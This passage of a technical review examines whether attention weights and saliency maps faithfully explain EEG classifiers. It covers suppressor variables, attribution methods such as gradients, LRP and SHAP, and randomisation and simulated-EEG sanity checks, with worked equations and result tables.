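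DSAINet, Ma and colleagues' network, has weights of the first two kinds. It combines all the electrodes before it forms tokens, so each token represents roughly an eighth of a second of signal from the whole head. Its attention maps therefore have no scalp location and can't support or contradict its frontal saliency map for depression.

Ma and colleagues use the attention maps to explain what the parts of DSAINet do. The network processes the tokens in two branches, one with short filters and one with long filters. One attention module works within each branch, and another passes information between them. On the dementia data, the maps were sparse within branches and diffuse between them. They take this as a sign that exchange between time scales is particularly important for resting EEG in brain disorders.

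A diffuse attention map doesn't show that a module is important. DSAINet multiplies the output of the between-branch module by a learned factor before adding it to the existing tokens. If that factor were close to zero, the map could look the same even though the module barely changed the tokens. Ma and colleagues don't report the factor's value.

Their retraining experiments are better evidence. Removing the between-branch module lowered accuracy on the dementia data from 59.7 to 57.7 percent, while removing the within-branch module lowered it to 59.0 percent. The larger drop without the between-branch module fits their interpretation, but standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.4 points leave the order uncertain. The experiments show that the modules help, but not that they help because of the patterns on the maps.

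### Electrode scores that match the textbook

*DBConformer* (2025) presents a network whose channel-attention module gives each electrode a score. The paper plots the scores for a batch of 32 trials on each of four data sets of imagined movement. The highest scores are repeatedly at C3, Cz and C4, and the paper concludes that they align well with known neurophysiology. It sensibly leaves out a fifth data set that has only those three electrodes. A match is still more likely to occur by chance than it would be on a cap with many electrodes. Zhou2016, one of the four data sets, has 14 electrodes, so a randomly placed patch of high scores would be centred on C3, Cz or C4 21 percent of the time.

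This analysis plots the scores but does not test whether changing them changes the predictions. The scores also cover only part of the network. Ma and colleagues, who used DBConformer as a baseline, describe it as having two parallel branches, one for timing and one for relations between channels. The attention module is in the second branch, so the timing branch could rely on other electrodes without affecting the scores.

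Even within one branch, an attention score is hard to interpret alone because later weights also scale the signal. Suppose a module multiplies the signal $h_c$ from each electrode by a score $g_c$, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight $u_c$. Each electrode then contributes $g_c u_c h_c$. If C3 has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 1, its combined factor is 0.8. If O1 has a score of 0.4 and a weight of 3, its combined factor is 1.2, so its signal is weighted more heavily despite its lower score. Halving every score and doubling every weight would change the map's values without changing any predictions.

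*Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection* (Hazra and Ghosh, 2025) presents a network that uses the phase-locking value of each pair of electrodes to compute the attention weights between them. This value measures how steadily two signals keep the same phase difference. Unlike the phase lag index that Peng and colleagues used, it does not discount volume conduction. Because the network receives these values as input, an attention map that resembles a connectivity map may partly repeat the input. Hazra and Ghosh also fit masks over electrodes and connections while requiring the prediction to stay consistent. This requirement ties the masks to the output, which plotting attention weights does not do.

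The choice of input can also limit what a comparison with known neurophysiology can test. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) analyses attention over channels and regions in a network that received only theta, which the researchers chose because earlier studies link it to workload. Because the network received no other band, the attention map could support a frontal location but not the importance of theta. The paper also reports comparable results with alpha.

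### Attention in EEG foundation models

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) made an electrode map for each layer of two EEG foundation models, REVE (22 layers) and NeuroRVQ (12 layers). They added up the attention weight each token received and averaged the totals over time, people and the parallel attention units called heads.

The attention maps differed between layers. After both models were fine-tuned to recognise actual movements, REVE's later layers concentrated on the expected regions. NeuroRVQ's middle layers also concentrated there, but its later layers shifted towards the back of the head. A paper could therefore report that NeuroRVQ agrees or disagrees with neurophysiology depending on which layer it shows.

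Širca and colleagues also set the signals from the central electrodes to zero, which lowered NeuroRVQ's balanced accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a control region. NeuroRVQ therefore depended on central electrodes even though its late attention maps pointed to the back of the head. One likely reason for the mismatch is that each layer mixes information across tokens. By a late layer, a token that began as O1 may mostly carry information from C3, but the map still plots it at O1.

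*Attention rollout* tries to account for this mixing by multiplying the attention grids of all $L$ layers, as Sarpong and Commey describe:

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{A^{(\ell)}+I}{2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. Rollout tracks the weights from layer to layer but still leaves out the values. Širca and colleagues do not accept it as an accurate breakdown of a prediction. They mainly use a form of LRP adapted to transformers, as do Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*.

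### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had debated years earlier whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the words using attention weights, much like DSAINet's pooling step. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with different weights should change the prediction.

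The attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradient. Kendall's tau between them averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, tau was about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weaker in the first network because each word's vector already contained information from the words around it.

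They then shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and the prediction often barely changed. Finally, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. It was often close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital summaries showing that a patient had diabetes. A few words usually indicated the diagnosis, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

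Such alternatives are easy to find because there are far more weights than conditions they must meet. If the output depends on a weighted sum $\sum_t\alpha_t s_t$, and three words have $s=(2,1,0)$, then the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 1. A film review in their data averages 179 words, so it has 179 weights, which must meet only two conditions, summing to 1 and keeping the score the same. DSAINet's pooling step has about 31 weights in each of two branches. For a two-class problem, these must meet three conditions, which leaves about 59 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction.

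Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights can't be set freely for each text, because a network computes them with a rule it learned along with the rest of the model. They therefore trained complete networks to reproduce the original network's predictions while keeping their attention as different from the original's as possible. In DSAINet's pooling step, the learned rule is a single list of 40 numbers used for every recording.

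They also tested whether attention was needed by fixing all the weights to be equal. In another test, they gave the weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Learned | 0.775 | 0.902 |
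| Original design | All equal | 0.706 | 0.879 |
| Original design | Trained to differ | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | All equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | From the original | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | From the imitator | 0.503 | 0.700 |

On film reviews, the imitator matched the original's accuracy even though its attention was very different (a divergence of 0.62). On the diabetes task, it lost accuracy at a similar divergence, but a version with a smaller divergence (0.41) kept the original score. Equally accurate networks can therefore have very different attention maps, though the maps can't vary as freely as Jain and Wallace's search implied.

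The results in the last two rows favour attention. The original weights helped the simple network, while on film reviews the imitator's weights made it perform worse than equal weights did. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But this test uses a second network, so it can't show how the original network used those words.

### What later work settled

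Later work has established that attention weights alone don't measure contribution, because the values matter too, and that a prediction doesn't determine a unique set of weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) partly remedies this with a projection that removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the layer's output. That part can be large. Each of DSAINet's four heads produces 10 numbers from about 31 weights. Keeping those numbers fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes at most 11 constraints, so each row of an attention map can change in at least 20 independent ways without affecting the head's output.

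Researchers still disagree about how often attention identifies what a model uses (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed attention heads and found that those with the largest weights were not necessarily the most important. It concludes that looking at weights without intervening cannot establish cause.

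### Testing attention in an EEG model

If a network does just as well with equal weights, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, there is little reason to interpret the learned ones. Ma and colleagues ran a version of this test by replacing DSAINet's pooling weights with a plain average. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on the dementia data and by 2.0 and 0.8 points on two data sets of imagined movement, so the learned pooling weights improve accuracy but are not essential for the task. *Spectral Priors vs. Attention* (2026) reports that a classical classifier using frequency features averaged over channels and time beat transformers on several measures on the same dementia data. The paper argues that resting EEG has few distinct events for attention over time to pick out.

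The five random seeds that Ma and colleagues used allow another check without new recordings. If attention maps differ as much between seeds as between diseases, the differences between diseases mean little.

The most direct test is to change the attention weights inside a trained network. *Attention Degradation* describes a useful order for doing this in language models, which is to confirm first that the intervention moved the weights (by 16 to 24 percent in its experiments) and then check whether behaviour changed in the predicted direction. For a channel-attention module, a researcher could lower the score at C3 by a fixed amount, hold the rest of the network constant and measure the change in the gap between the logits for left-hand and right-hand movement. The researcher could then repeat the same reduction at many other electrodes for comparison. If C3 matters more than the others,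 lowering its score should change the gap more, and in the direction predicted beforehand.

A removal test can then check the electrodes themselves. *CAMAL* (2026) tests images by deleting pixels in order of attention and, separately, adding them back in the same order. If attention is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly as pixels are deleted and rise quickly as they are restored. For EEG, the researcher would delete and restore electrodes, and compare the result with doing the same in random order.

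## Why a faithful map can mark channels that carry no signal of interest

A network can depend on an electrode that picks up no sign of the condition, because it may use that channel only to cancel noise in another. Deleting the electrode would then change the network's output, so an accurate map will highlight it, even though a neurologist would expect nothing at that part of the scalp. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this for linear classifiers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

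### Forward and backward models

A forward model describes how sources produce a recording. If $x$ is the list of voltages at all channels at one moment and $s$ is the activity of the sources, then

$$x=As+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each column of $A$ is an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of one source at every channel. This is close to the physics of EEG, because volume conduction adds up the sources at each electrode.

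A backward model works in the opposite direction and estimates the sources from the recording:

$$\hat s=W^\top x.$$

Each column of $W$ is an extraction filter, a set of channel weights. A linear classifier is a backward model with a single filter, $w$, and a cut-off.

A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so it can look quite unlike the pattern. Suppose Fz records a brain signal $s$ plus blinks $d$, while Fp1 records only the blinks. Subtracting Fp1 from Fz recovers $s$ exactly. The filter is (1, −1), with weights of equal size, but the pattern is (1, 0) because the brain signal never reaches Fp1. Fp1 is a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no relation to the label but the classifier has to use it to remove the blinks from Fz.

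The same thing can happen with time points. A classifier that detects responses to a stimulus may subtract the voltage before the stimulus from the voltage after it. A map over time would then highlight the period before the stimulus, which contains no response to it.

### Two channels, one signal

In the main example that Haufe and colleagues give, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Within each class, the covariance of the two channels is

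$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative entries mean that when noise raises channel 1, it tends to lower channel 2. Channel 2 therefore carries information about the noise in channel 1 but none about the class.

For normally distributed data like these, linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible classifier. Its weights are

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix}0.15&0.30\\0.30&1.02\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

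The classifier adds twice channel 2 to channel 1. This leaves the class averages at 1.5 and −1.5 but reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.92 for the combination, and 0.04 for channel 2 alone, which differs from zero only by chance. The error rate falls from about 7 percent with channel 1 alone to 1 percent with both.

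Haufe and colleagues proved that every linear backward model has exactly one corresponding forward model, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the extracted sources. Its patterns are

$$A=\Sigma_x W\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ that of the extracted sources. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, the covariance of each channel with the output. Pooling the two classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so

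$$a\propto\begin{pmatrix}3.27&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.67\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. A correct gradient map therefore gives channel 2 twice the score of channel 1, although channel 2 carries no information about the class. The map (1, 0) would misdescribe the classifier by leaving out a channel the classifier needs, even though it would look right to a neurologist.

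Other measures of importance also give channel 2 a score. The values below follow from the means and covariance above.

| Measure | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Input times gradient, average size | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy lost when the channel is set to zero | 49 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy lost when the channel is shuffled between recordings | 49 points | 11 points |
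| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling channel 2 does more damage than deleting it, because the shuffled values add noise instead of cancelling it.

Channel 2 ranks first only in the first row, partly because its voltages are small and need a large weight. If researchers rescale both channels to the same spread, as Ma and colleagues did, its gradient falls to 0.43 times that of channel 1. But a suppressor can still have the largest gradient after rescaling. Suppose volume conduction brings the same signal and the same blinks to two electrodes, each with a little noise of its own, while a third electrode records only the blinks. The best classifier averages the first two and subtracts the third, with weights ½, ½ and −1. If the signal is ±1 and the blinks have a standard deviation of 2, the third electrode's gradient after rescaling is about 1.8 times that of either of the others.

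### Filters and patterns in larger recordings

Haufe and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated data from 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared at the upper and lower left, and a stronger distractor appeared at the upper left and upper right. Over 100 data sets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at 0.44 with the true signal pattern. Versions that penalise large weights reached 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

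Every filter had large weights at the upper right, where there was no signal. These weights were stable from one data set to the next, so neither a significance test nor a replication would have shown that they marked a place without signal. A penalty that forces most weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because a classifier may need the suppressor to perform well.

They also analysed five minutes of real EEG from a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed. They extracted the five components with the clearest alpha rhythm and tried to explain each scalp map by a single source in the brain. The patterns fitted with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, with sources in motor and visual areas, while the filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56. All five filters had their largest weights at central electrodes, even though three of the rhythms came from the occipital cortex. A reader who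 took these filters for maps of brain activity would have placed a visual rhythm near the motor cortex.

Patterns have weaknesses too. For linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label, which researchers can calculate without training a classifier. An expert who finds the pattern plausible has therefore learned about the recordings but hardly anything about the classifier. Covariance also grows with amplitude. If patients blink slightly more than controls, large blink voltages at Fp1 can produce a larger value in the pattern than a small brain signal that is much more closely related to the diagnosis.

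The formula also works poorly for resting EEG, where the classes usually differ in the power of a rhythm rather than in average voltage. A 10-hertz wave that is twice as strong in patients still averages zero in both groups, so its voltage has no covariance with the diagnosis. Researchers can use power as the input instead, but Haufe and colleagues warn that linear models of such transformed data can't recover the true sources, because sources add in voltage, not in power.

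### Suppressors in common attribution methods

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what the usual attribution methods do with a suppressor. In their two-channel problem, the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only channel 1 depends on the class. The best classifier has weights in the ratio

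$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, the ratio is again 2. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two channels is uncorrelated, which volume conduction makes very unlikely in EEG.

The gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and permutation all give the suppressor a nonzero score in this problem. SHAP (a family of approximations to Shapley values) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one recording, do the same. A version of SHAP that allows for correlations between inputs still gives the suppressor a nonzero score. The few methods that give it zero, including the activation pattern, all use the correlations in the training data.

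Deep networks are not linear, but they offer no escape. A method that marks suppressors in the simplest networks gives no guarantee of leaving them out in complicated ones. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with three channels:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The label is positive when the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The ideal score is $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$, and its gradient is

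$$(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1-s_2).$$

Channel 3 records only the distractor, but its gradient is zero only when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal. If these two signals are independent and equally strong, the average size of $s_1-s_2$ is about 1.4 times that of either signal. An averaged saliency map of this score would therefore be brightest at channel 3.

Their remedy, PatternLocal, calculates an activation pattern from recordings similar to the one being explained. In the example, it gives channel 3 a score near zero. But the cancellation requires a reasonably wide neighbourhood of recordings. If the recordings are nearly identical, the remaining variation is nearly uncorrelated across channels, and the pattern reverts to the gradient.

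Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, measured the problem on 100 simulated data sets with the same 8-by-8 layout. They scored each map by how well it separated pixels related to the class from unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. LRP and SHAP did moderately well, and activation patterns came close to 1. LRP and the permutation methods gave much less importance to the corner with only signal than to the corner with only the distractor.

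These scores measure agreement with the data. A permutation map could describe the classifier accurately and still score 0.6, because the classifier needs the distractor pixels. PatternNet, an extension of activation patterns to neural networks, was among the best methods. But its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images themselves, which suggests they mostly reflected the training data as a whole.

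### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn the objection into a formal requirement. An attribution method has the statistical association property if

$$x_j\ \text{receives importance}\;\Rightarrow\;x_j\not\perp y,$$

which means that it marks only inputs that are statistically related to the label. They argue that users take this for granted whenever they use a map to check a model, discover something about a disease or choose a target for treatment. The last use is the riskiest. If one of the possible stimulation targets in *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* is a suppressor, stimulating it could change the model's output without affecting the disease.

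The property is easy to satisfy without describing a model. A blank map has it, and so does a plain comparison of patients with controls at each electrode. The property also applies to each input separately, so a method that satisfies it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the three-channel example, the label depends on whether two signals have the same sign, so neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is related to the label by itself. A method with the property would have to leave all three channels unmarked, including the two that carry the signals.

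Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge this limit and look for a way to study inputs together without marking suppressors. They explain suppression with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their model, blood glucose is on average

$$85+0.4\times\text{carbohydrate in grams}+40\ \text{if the patient has diabetes}.$$

A glucose reading of 125 is typical of a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, and also of a diabetic patient who ate none. Given this reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it already explains the glucose level. Shapley values therefore show high carbohydrate intake as evidence against diabetes. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

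Martin and Haufe avoid this by calculating what would happen if someone intervened to set the other inputs instead of observing them. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what. For scalp EEG the diagram is fairly simple, since electrodes record the brain but don't influence each other. Setting the voltage at F3 would therefore leave the relation between Fz and the diagnosis unchanged, so the method reduces to testing each electrode alone and again misses combinations.

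### Importance to the model as a goal of its own

A developer who wants to know which inputs a network needs has good reason to prefer the map that includes suppressors. Both groups of critics accept this. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues allow that influence on the output can be useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to remove unused inputs. In the two-channel example, if the developer of a cheaper headset dropped channel 2 because its pattern was zero, the error rate would rise from 1 to 7 percent, so for this purpose the channel's score is not a false positive.

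The critics' stronger argument is that "uses a channel" is ambiguous. In the example with Fz and Fp1, changing the recorded number at Fp1 alone changes the classifier's output, but a real blink changes both channels equally and leaves the output the same. So the classifier needs Fp1, but blinks don't affect its decisions. Haufe and colleagues conclude that removal tests have the same weakness as the maps, because deleting a suppressor such as Fp1 lowers accuracy and makes a method that marked it look faithful. That method is faithful to what the classifier needs, but its map doesn't show that the suppressor carries information about the condition.

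This ambiguity affects the peaks at Fp1 and Fp2 that Ma and colleagues found for mental arithmetic. The network might use blinks as a shortcut for recognising arithmetic, or it might subtract them to get a cleaner brain signal, which would be good practice. The gradient can be large in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks on images, and concludes that attribution methods alone can't tell a suppressor from a shortcut. If a classifier trained on the eye channels alone performs at chance, subtraction is the better explanation.

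### How often suppressors lead the map

Stefan Haufe is an author of most of the papers that make this objection, including the benchmark. This hardly matters for the algebra, but it does matter when judging how often suppressors dominate real maps, because the simulations contained a strong distractor by design.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, tested this with more realistic noise. They used five minutes of resting activity from 38 good channels, recorded with electrodes implanted in the brain of one patient with epilepsy. They simulated an experiment with two conditions by adding an artificial response to one of them, and varied the strength of the response and the number of channels that contained it. Then they trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by weight.

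Channels without the added response received weight mainly when the response was weak, and they seldom ranked in the top ten. This is probably because a strong response separates the conditions by itself, so the classifier gains little from cancelling noise. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes serve as a proxy for the real difference between conditions, but that researchers can't easily tell whether this is true of their own data.

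The result is less reassuring for scalp EEG. Scalp electrodes share much more noise than implanted electrodes, which sit next to their sources, so a classifier has more noise to cancel. Single-trial responses on the scalp are also weak, and weak responses produced the false positives. The top-ten measure also forces errors when fewer than ten channels respond. The researchers estimate that only 2 to 20 percent of channels respond in typical implanted recordings, or at most about 8 of 38, so any complete list of ten must include at least two channels without a response. The finding therefore mainly applies to strong responses spread over many channels.

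### Reading a channel from two tests

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, treat suppressors as useful information. They propose two tests for each feature of the recording, such as alpha power at one site. The encoding test checks whether the feature by itself varies with the condition, and the decoding test checks whether it improves the prediction when all the other features are available. If researchers assign the condition at random before they record the brain, the two results together support the following interpretations.

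| Varies with the condition | Improves the prediction | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the condition |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect, through other measured features |
| No | Yes | Context that helps to interpret other features |
| No | No | Irrelevant to this experiment |

The third row describes suppressors. Weichwald and colleagues object to calling them confounds, because a suppressor shows that two features share a cause or that one influences the other.

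The second row shows the opposite problem, in which a classifier ignores a feature that responds to the condition. Weichwald and colleagues found this in EEG from 17 men who were cued either to rest or to plan a reach for a target. They separated the recordings into six components and measured alpha power in each. Alpha power varied with the instruction in all six, but only two components, over the sensorimotor and visual cortex, improved the prediction. A faithful map of that classifier could leave the other four unmarked.

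The conclusion about those four rests on a lack of evidence. The classifiers were right only 69 percent of the time on average, and a better classifier or more data might have shown that they were useful. The readings also assume that the statistical relations reflect the causal structure and that no effects cancel out by coincidence.

The table supports weaker conclusions about depression or dementia, because nobody can assign a diagnosis at random. A channel that passes both tests may reflect medication or age instead of the disease. The third row still holds, so researchers can identify probable suppressors in patient studies. They could publish a map for each test, using the same features for both.

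### What a mismatch and a match leave open

An unexpected peak is weaker evidence against a network than it seems. In the earlier illustration, a mismatch lowered a reader's belief that a network relied on activity related to the condition from 50 to 20 percent. Suppose suppressors raise the chance of a mismatch from 0.1 to 0.3 for networks that do use the right activity and leave it at 0.4 for the others. The belief after a mismatch is now

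$$\frac{0.5\times0.3}{0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.4}\approx43\%.$$

A researcher who discards every network with a surprising map would therefore lose many good ones, perhaps including the best, because cancelling noise improves accuracy.

A match with known physiology doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a method can produce the expected picture by leaving out the channels that a network uses to cancel noise. The fMRI study by Thomas and colleagues showed that closer agreement with physiology doesn't make one method a better guide to a network than another. If Ma and colleagues replaced their gradient maps with activation patterns and the peaks moved from Fp1 and Fp2 to Fz, the new maps would fit the literature on workload better, but the network would still rely on Fp1 and Fp2 as much as before.

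## Tests with simulated EEG and randomised models

With real EEG, nobody knows in advance which inputs a network relies on, so researchers can't directly check its saliency map against a known answer. They can instead build artificial recordings, plant a signal that distinguishes the classes, and check whether the map highlights it. They can also scramble the network's weights or train it on shuffled labels, and check whether the map changes.

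Each test detects a fault that the other misses. A program that coloured each electrode by the size of its voltage would find a large signal planted in simulated EEG, but it would fail the randomisation test because its map would be the same for every network. Picking colours at random would pass the randomisation test, since the map would change every time, but would not find the planted signal.

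### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced both kinds of scrambling for image classifiers. In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They point out that if a map looks the same after a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

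The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a network. Most people who expect a bird classifier to look at the bird would accept an outline of the bird as confirmation.

For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the sign of the scores. The rank correlation between the original and scrambled maps fell to zero almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs. With absolute values it stayed high, and the shape of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply a slope by the input, so the input shows through whatever the slope is. Suppose the inputs and the two sets of slopes are independent, normally distributed random numbers with a mean of zero. The signed maps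 then have a correlation of zero, but the unsigned maps have a correlation of

$$\frac{\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)\frac{2}{\pi}}{1-\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^2}\approx 0.39,$$

because a large input makes both scores large.

Scalp maps are especially prone to this problem because most average absolute values over time. If the randomised gradients have the same typical size at every electrode, an averaged map of input times gradient ranks the electrodes by signal amplitude. In recordings that have not been rescaled, blinks would then make Fp1 and Fp2 the brightest electrodes, even if the network had learned nothing.

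### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome also depends on the images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, only the digit stands out from the black background, so a trained network should use it and an untrained network will respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can therefore look alike even if the saliency method is sound. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison between networks because it influences both the trained network and the images.

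Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided Backpropagation marked the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for untrained networks, so it passed the kind of test it had failed in the earlier study. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that a method can fail this kind of test on one task and pass it on another.

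Passing a weight randomisation test doesn't prove much either. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that pure noise gets an excellent score. These tests often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which estimates how alike two images look to people, and a low similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation counts as a good score. SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is zero for independent noise. Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be noisy, so they may score well just because of the noise. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the images and measured how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP described the network better than the gradient did, which reversed the ranking from the weight test.

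Their second objection concerns scrambling from the top. A network can be split into lower layers $\phi$ and upper layers $g$, so that $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to an input, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should therefore give that input a low score both before and after $g$ is scrambled.

Many EEG networks are vulnerable to this because they combine the electrodes in an early layer. If that layer computes mixtures $h_k=\sum_c W_{kc}x_c$ at each moment, the slope for electrode $c$ is

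$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_c}=\sum_k W_{kc}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}.$$

Scrambling the later layers changes the second factor but not the learned weights $W$. The map therefore correctly continues to show an electrode with tiny weights as dark, and tends to show one with large weights as bright, which is also correct. Testing a network like that of Ma and colleagues would also require scrambling the layer that combines the electrodes.

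Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The "smooth" version of the test averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient methods lost the most. The "efficient" version scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disorderly the map becomes:

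$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map after scrambling, and $p_i$ is the share of scores that fall in the $i$-th bin of a histogram. If 70 percent of the original scores fall in one bin and 10 percent in each of three others, the entropy $\xi$ is 0.94. If scrambling spreads the scores evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and $q$ is 0.47.

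In this version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient. Random maps generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but LRP, Grad-CAM and a smoothed gradient sometimes ranked below them. Every method's maps changed somewhat after scrambling, so all the methods passed a yes-or-no test, but all scored poorly on the amount of change. Hedström and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish the quality of an explanation.

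The efficient version has a serious limitation for scalp maps because a histogram does not record location. If scrambling moved the peak from F3 to O1 but left the set of scores unchanged, $q$ would be zero, even though a neurologist would see a completely different map.

A good method must therefore produce a different map when the network changes, provided that the task is one where this change should affect the map. Passing this test isn't enough to show that a method is good, because maps of random colours would also differ.

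### Twelve methods on simulated EEG

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated EEG with SEREEGA, a program that places artificial sources inside a model of the head and computes the voltages they produce on the scalp, which reproduces volume conduction. Each recording had 62 channels and lasted one second, with 250 samples. Dozens of these sources produced pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, much like the background of real EEG. A little white noise was added to represent noise from the electronics.

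They trained separate networks for three tasks.

| Task | Classes | What distinguished the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 4 | A positive peak at 60 ms, a positive peak at 900 ms, or a negative peak at 500 ms from either of two groups of sources |
| Frequency | 4 | A burst at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 hertz |
| Location | 2 | A source on the left or on the right |

They repeated each task at five noise levels. The planted signal's amplitude was about two thirds of the noise's at the lowest level and about one fourteenth at the highest.

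| Signal-to-noise ratio | Timing accuracy | Frequency accuracy | Location accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 decibels | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 decibels | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 decibels | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| −19 decibels | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 decibels | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

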